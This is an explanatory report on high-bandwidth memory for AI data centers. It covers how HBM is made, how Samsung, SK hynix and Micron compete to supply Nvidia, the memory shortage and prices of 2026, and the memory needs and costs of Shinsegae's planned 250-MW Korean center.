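A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes (GB) and fits on one GPU in a GB200 rack. If the model uses every parameter for each token, the GPU has to read all 70 GB from memory each time. At about 8,000 GB a second, that takes 70 ÷ 8,000 seconds, or 8.75 milliseconds, which limits one user to 114 tokens a second. The arithmetic for a token, about 140 billion operations, takes only around 0.03 milliseconds. With ordinary server memory, at perhaps 500 GB a second, the same model would generate about seven tokens a second.

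A GPU can make better use of each reading by serving many users at once. With 50 users it could write up to 5,700 tokens a second in total, although each user would still get no more than 114. The earlier estimate of what Shinsegae's own shops need assumes this kind of sharing, at 1,000 tokens a second per GPU. But the GPU also has to store a running record of each conversation and read it for every token, and the record of a long conversation can take up several gigabytes. The amount and speed of memory therefore limit how many customers can share a GPU.

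Reflection AI's Beam reads less data from memory because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, but storing all of them takes at least three such GPUs.

### How manufacturers build HBM

HBM stores data in the same kind of cells as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. To make it, the manufacturer stacks 8 or 12 thin DRAM chips and connects them vertically through thousands of tiny copper-filled holes in each chip, called through-silicon vias. A base chip at the bottom of the stack handles traffic with the GPU.

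Several of these stacks then sit beside the GPU on a silicon interposer, a thin slab with very fine wiring. Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages* includes a drawing of this layout. The fine wiring makes room for 2,048 data connections per stack in HBM4, the newest generation in production, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module. The short distance between the stacks and the GPU also saves electricity.

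A memory stack works only if every layer does, so even a low defect rate per layer can ruin many stacks. If each layer had a 97 percent chance of coming through stacking intact, for example, only 69 percent of 12-layer stacks would work (0.97¹²), compared with 78 percent of 8-layer stacks. Even experienced manufacturers struggle with new generations. In June 2026, the market research firm TrendForce reported that SK hynix had trouble aligning HBM4's data signals. The problem delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026).

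HBM also uses a lot of silicon. Micron, the third large producer and an American company, has said a bit of HBM3E, the previous generation, takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of standard server memory. TrendForce expected HBM to use 22 percent of the three companies' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but provide only 9 percent of DRAM bits, according to Silicon Almanac. A Samsung executive expects HBM's share of the industry's DRAM wafer capacity to approach 30 percent in 2027, as 卜 (2026) reported in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*. When manufacturers move wafers to HBM, they make less ordinary memory for servers, laptops and phones.

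Samsung and SK hynix are adding equipment, but probably not fast enough. TrendForce expects their combined stacking capacity to grow by about 42 percent by the end of 2027, while capacity for joining HBM to GPUs grows by about 83 percent (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). If so, memory will limit the supply of AI chips more than packaging does.

Chip designers are considering memory stacks with 8 layers instead of 12, so that the same number of memory chips can go into more GPUs. Each gigabyte would cost 10 to 20 percent more because every stack still needs its own base chip, according to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). Unconfirmed press reports name Nvidia as one of the companies planning this change.

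### Which companies supply Nvidia

SK hynix built its lead as a key supplier of HBM3 and HBM3E to Nvidia. Samsung was slower. It first said in October 2025 that it was supplying HBM3E to major customers including Nvidia, easing investors' doubts about whether its chips could pass quality tests, according to Financial News' *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025).

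Samsung has caught up quickly in 2026. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports HBM revenue estimates from the research firm Counterpoint, and *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports TrendForce's figures for all DRAM. Both sets of data appear side by side below.

| Company | Share of HBM revenue, January to March 2026 | Share of HBM revenue, April to June 2026 | Share of all DRAM revenue, July to September 2026 |
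|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 58% | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 20.6% |

Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein based these rough estimates on exports from the Korean regions where each company produces HBM. The bank UBS expects the two companies to be almost level in 2027, with Samsung shipping 41 percent of HBM bits and SK hynix 39 percent.

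Part of the reason is the move from HBM3E, used in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, to HBM4, used in its newer Rubin GPUs. Samsung began mass shipments of HBM4 in February 2026, months before SK hynix reached full production. SK hynix expected its HBM4 sales to overtake its HBM3E sales in the fourth quarter, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

Chung's family tie to the chairman of Samsung Electronics gives Shinsegae no obvious advantage in getting memory chips, because Nvidia decides whose memory goes into its GPUs. An order with Nvidia matters much more to Shinsegae than a contact at Samsung or SK hynix. TrendForce expects Nvidia to account for 42 percent of all HBM demand in 2027. Sean wrote that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October 2026, mostly because of multi-year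 memory purchases.

### Profits, prices and the shortage in 2026

SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80 percent. At that rate, it took less than nine hours to earn as much as E-mart's operating profit for all of 2025. Samsung Electronics made 107.4 trillion won, including 106.5 trillion from chips, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). It made about 254 trillion won in the first nine months of the year.

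Most of this money came from ordinary memory rather than HBM, which Bernstein estimates brought in about 12 percent of Samsung's DRAM revenue in the third quarter and 14 percent of SK hynix's. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369 percent from a year earlier to nearly $200 billion, while the number of bits sold rose only about 4 percent, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Higher prices therefore explain nearly all of the increase. *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다* (권, 2026) reported that the average price of one common type of PC memory chip rose from $13 to $26 between March and September.

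Ordinary memory has become so expensive that HBM looks cheap. TrendForce puts HBM's average price for 2026 at $1.67 per gigabit (one-eighth of a gigabyte), while Counterpoint puts the average for all DRAM at $1.90 in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because the firms and periods differ. But HBM needs three times as much wafer, so manufacturers have little reason to sell it for less than ordinary memory, and when SK hynix's HBM4 was late, the company moved some capacity to ordinary memory. This helps explain why TrendForce expects the price of HBM to rise 122 percent to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027.

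High memory prices have also hurt Samsung's customers and its other businesses. Memory is one of the costs reducing profits at phone and television makers. Samsung's phone and appliance division lost 800 billion won in the third quarter, according to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026).

Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. SK hynix told investors that customers want more than twice what it can supply and that its DRAM and HBM capacity is effectively sold out through 2029, as 董 (2026) reported in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The company expects shortages until 2030, but it has an interest in convincing customers of this because worried customers sign long contracts. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to keep rising in the first half of 2027, then by no more than 5 percent a quarter in the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth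 Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible downturn in 2029, Chiang (2026) wrote in *Sigmaintell*.

### How much memory the Korean center would need

The amount of HBM in a 250-MW center depends on which GPUs the partners buy. A GB200 GPU has about 186 GB. Nvidia designed Rubin with 288 GB, in eight stacks of 12 layers each. Using 8-layer stacks of the same chips would reduce that to 192 GB. The table combines these amounts with the GPU counts worked out earlier.

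| GPUs and what 250 MW covers | Number of GPUs | HBM in the center | Share of a year's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, whole site | 96,000 | 18 million GB | 0.36% |
| Rubin with 12-layer stacks, whole site | 58,000 | 17 million GB | 0.33% |
| Rubin with 8-layer stacks, whole site | 58,000 | 11 million GB | 0.22% |
| GB200, computers only | 135,000 | 25 million GB | 0.50% |

The last column assumes that the industry makes 5 billion GB of HBM a year, which two rough calculations support. The first divides Bernstein's revenue estimates by TrendForce's average price, which gives about 1.2 billion GB a quarter for the two Korean companies, or nearly 1.5 billion with Micron at its second-quarter share. The second uses Counterpoint's revenue and price figures, which imply that the industry sold about 13 billion GB of all types of DRAM in the third quarter. If HBM was 9 percent of that,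 it came to 1.2 billion GB. At these rates, annual output would be between 4.7 and 6 billion GB.

The whole center would use about as much HBM as the world now makes in a day or two. Even the 8.4 GW of data centers the government wants by 2029 would use only about a tenth of a year's output at the current rate.

Shinsegae would notice the cost more. At TrendForce's 2027 price, 17 million GB of HBM would cost Nvidia about $500 million, up from $220 million at the 2026 price. If Nvidia passed on only the difference, the center's racks would cost roughly 7 percent more than the $4 billion estimated earlier.

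In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each general-purpose processor also has up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, about three times as much as in the previous generation, according to 凤凰网. With one processor for every two GPUs, 58,000 GPUs would come with about 43 million GB of this memory, more than twice the amount of HBM. At Counterpoint's average price, it would cost about $660 million, compared with well under $200 million a year earlier.

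Large cloud companies face the same increases. TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) that DRAM and storage chips would take up 47 percent of their capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Shinsegae's share would probably be lower because it plans to fill its building with GPUs, while the cloud companies also buy many ordinary servers. But a budget based on early 2026 prices could be hundreds of millions of dollars too low. The partners may not buy their first chips until 2028, and nobody can predict with much confidence what memory will cost then.

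### Selling chips and filling a building

Samsung and SK hynix can sell memory for AI data centers anywhere, whereas Shinsegae would have to find customers for one building in South Korea. If Shinsegae canceled its project, Nvidia would put the same memory into racks for another customer, perhaps in Texas or Malaysia.

The memory companies also get commitments before they expand. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers that cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually last five years, set a price range and require deposits, according to 董. Samsung plans to sell 60 to 70 percent of its memory capacity in a similar way. Buyers of computing might hesitate to pay a deposit to Shinsegae, which has never run an AI cloud.

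If AI spending fell sharply, both memory makers and data center owners would suffer. Memory prices can drop quickly, and forecasters have missed such turns before. In November 2018, an industry statistics group expected memory revenue to fall by 0.3 percent the following year, but revenue fell by 32.6 percent, according to Silicon Almanac. Long contracts would soften a similar fall, though customers in trouble might try to renegotiate them. A data center owner could see the hourly rental price of its GPUs drop while its loan and chip lease payments stayed the same.

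If costs stayed the same, SK hynix's revenue could fall by nearly 80 percent from its third-quarter level before the company made an operating loss, compared with a fall of about 1 percent from 2025 revenue for E-mart. A downturn could help Shinsegae if it came before the partners ordered their GPUs, because chips would be cheaper. But if it came in 2029, as Sigmaintell thinks possible, the data center's first phase might be about to open with GPUs bought at the earlier, higher prices.

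South Korea as a whole shares this risk. The two companies' chip businesses made about 190 trillion won of operating profit in the third quarter, equal to nearly 30 percent of the country's average quarterly output in 2025, when GDP was roughly 2,600 trillion won. SK hynix's shares rose 10.9 percent on October 28, the day it published its results, and the main Korean stock index rose more than 6 percent. The profits add less to economic growth than their size suggests, because governments usually report growth with price changes excluded, and most of the chipmakers' gains in 2026 came from higher chip prices. The money still reaches the country through taxes, wages, dividends and new factories, and much of it would disappear if memory prices returned to 2025 levels.
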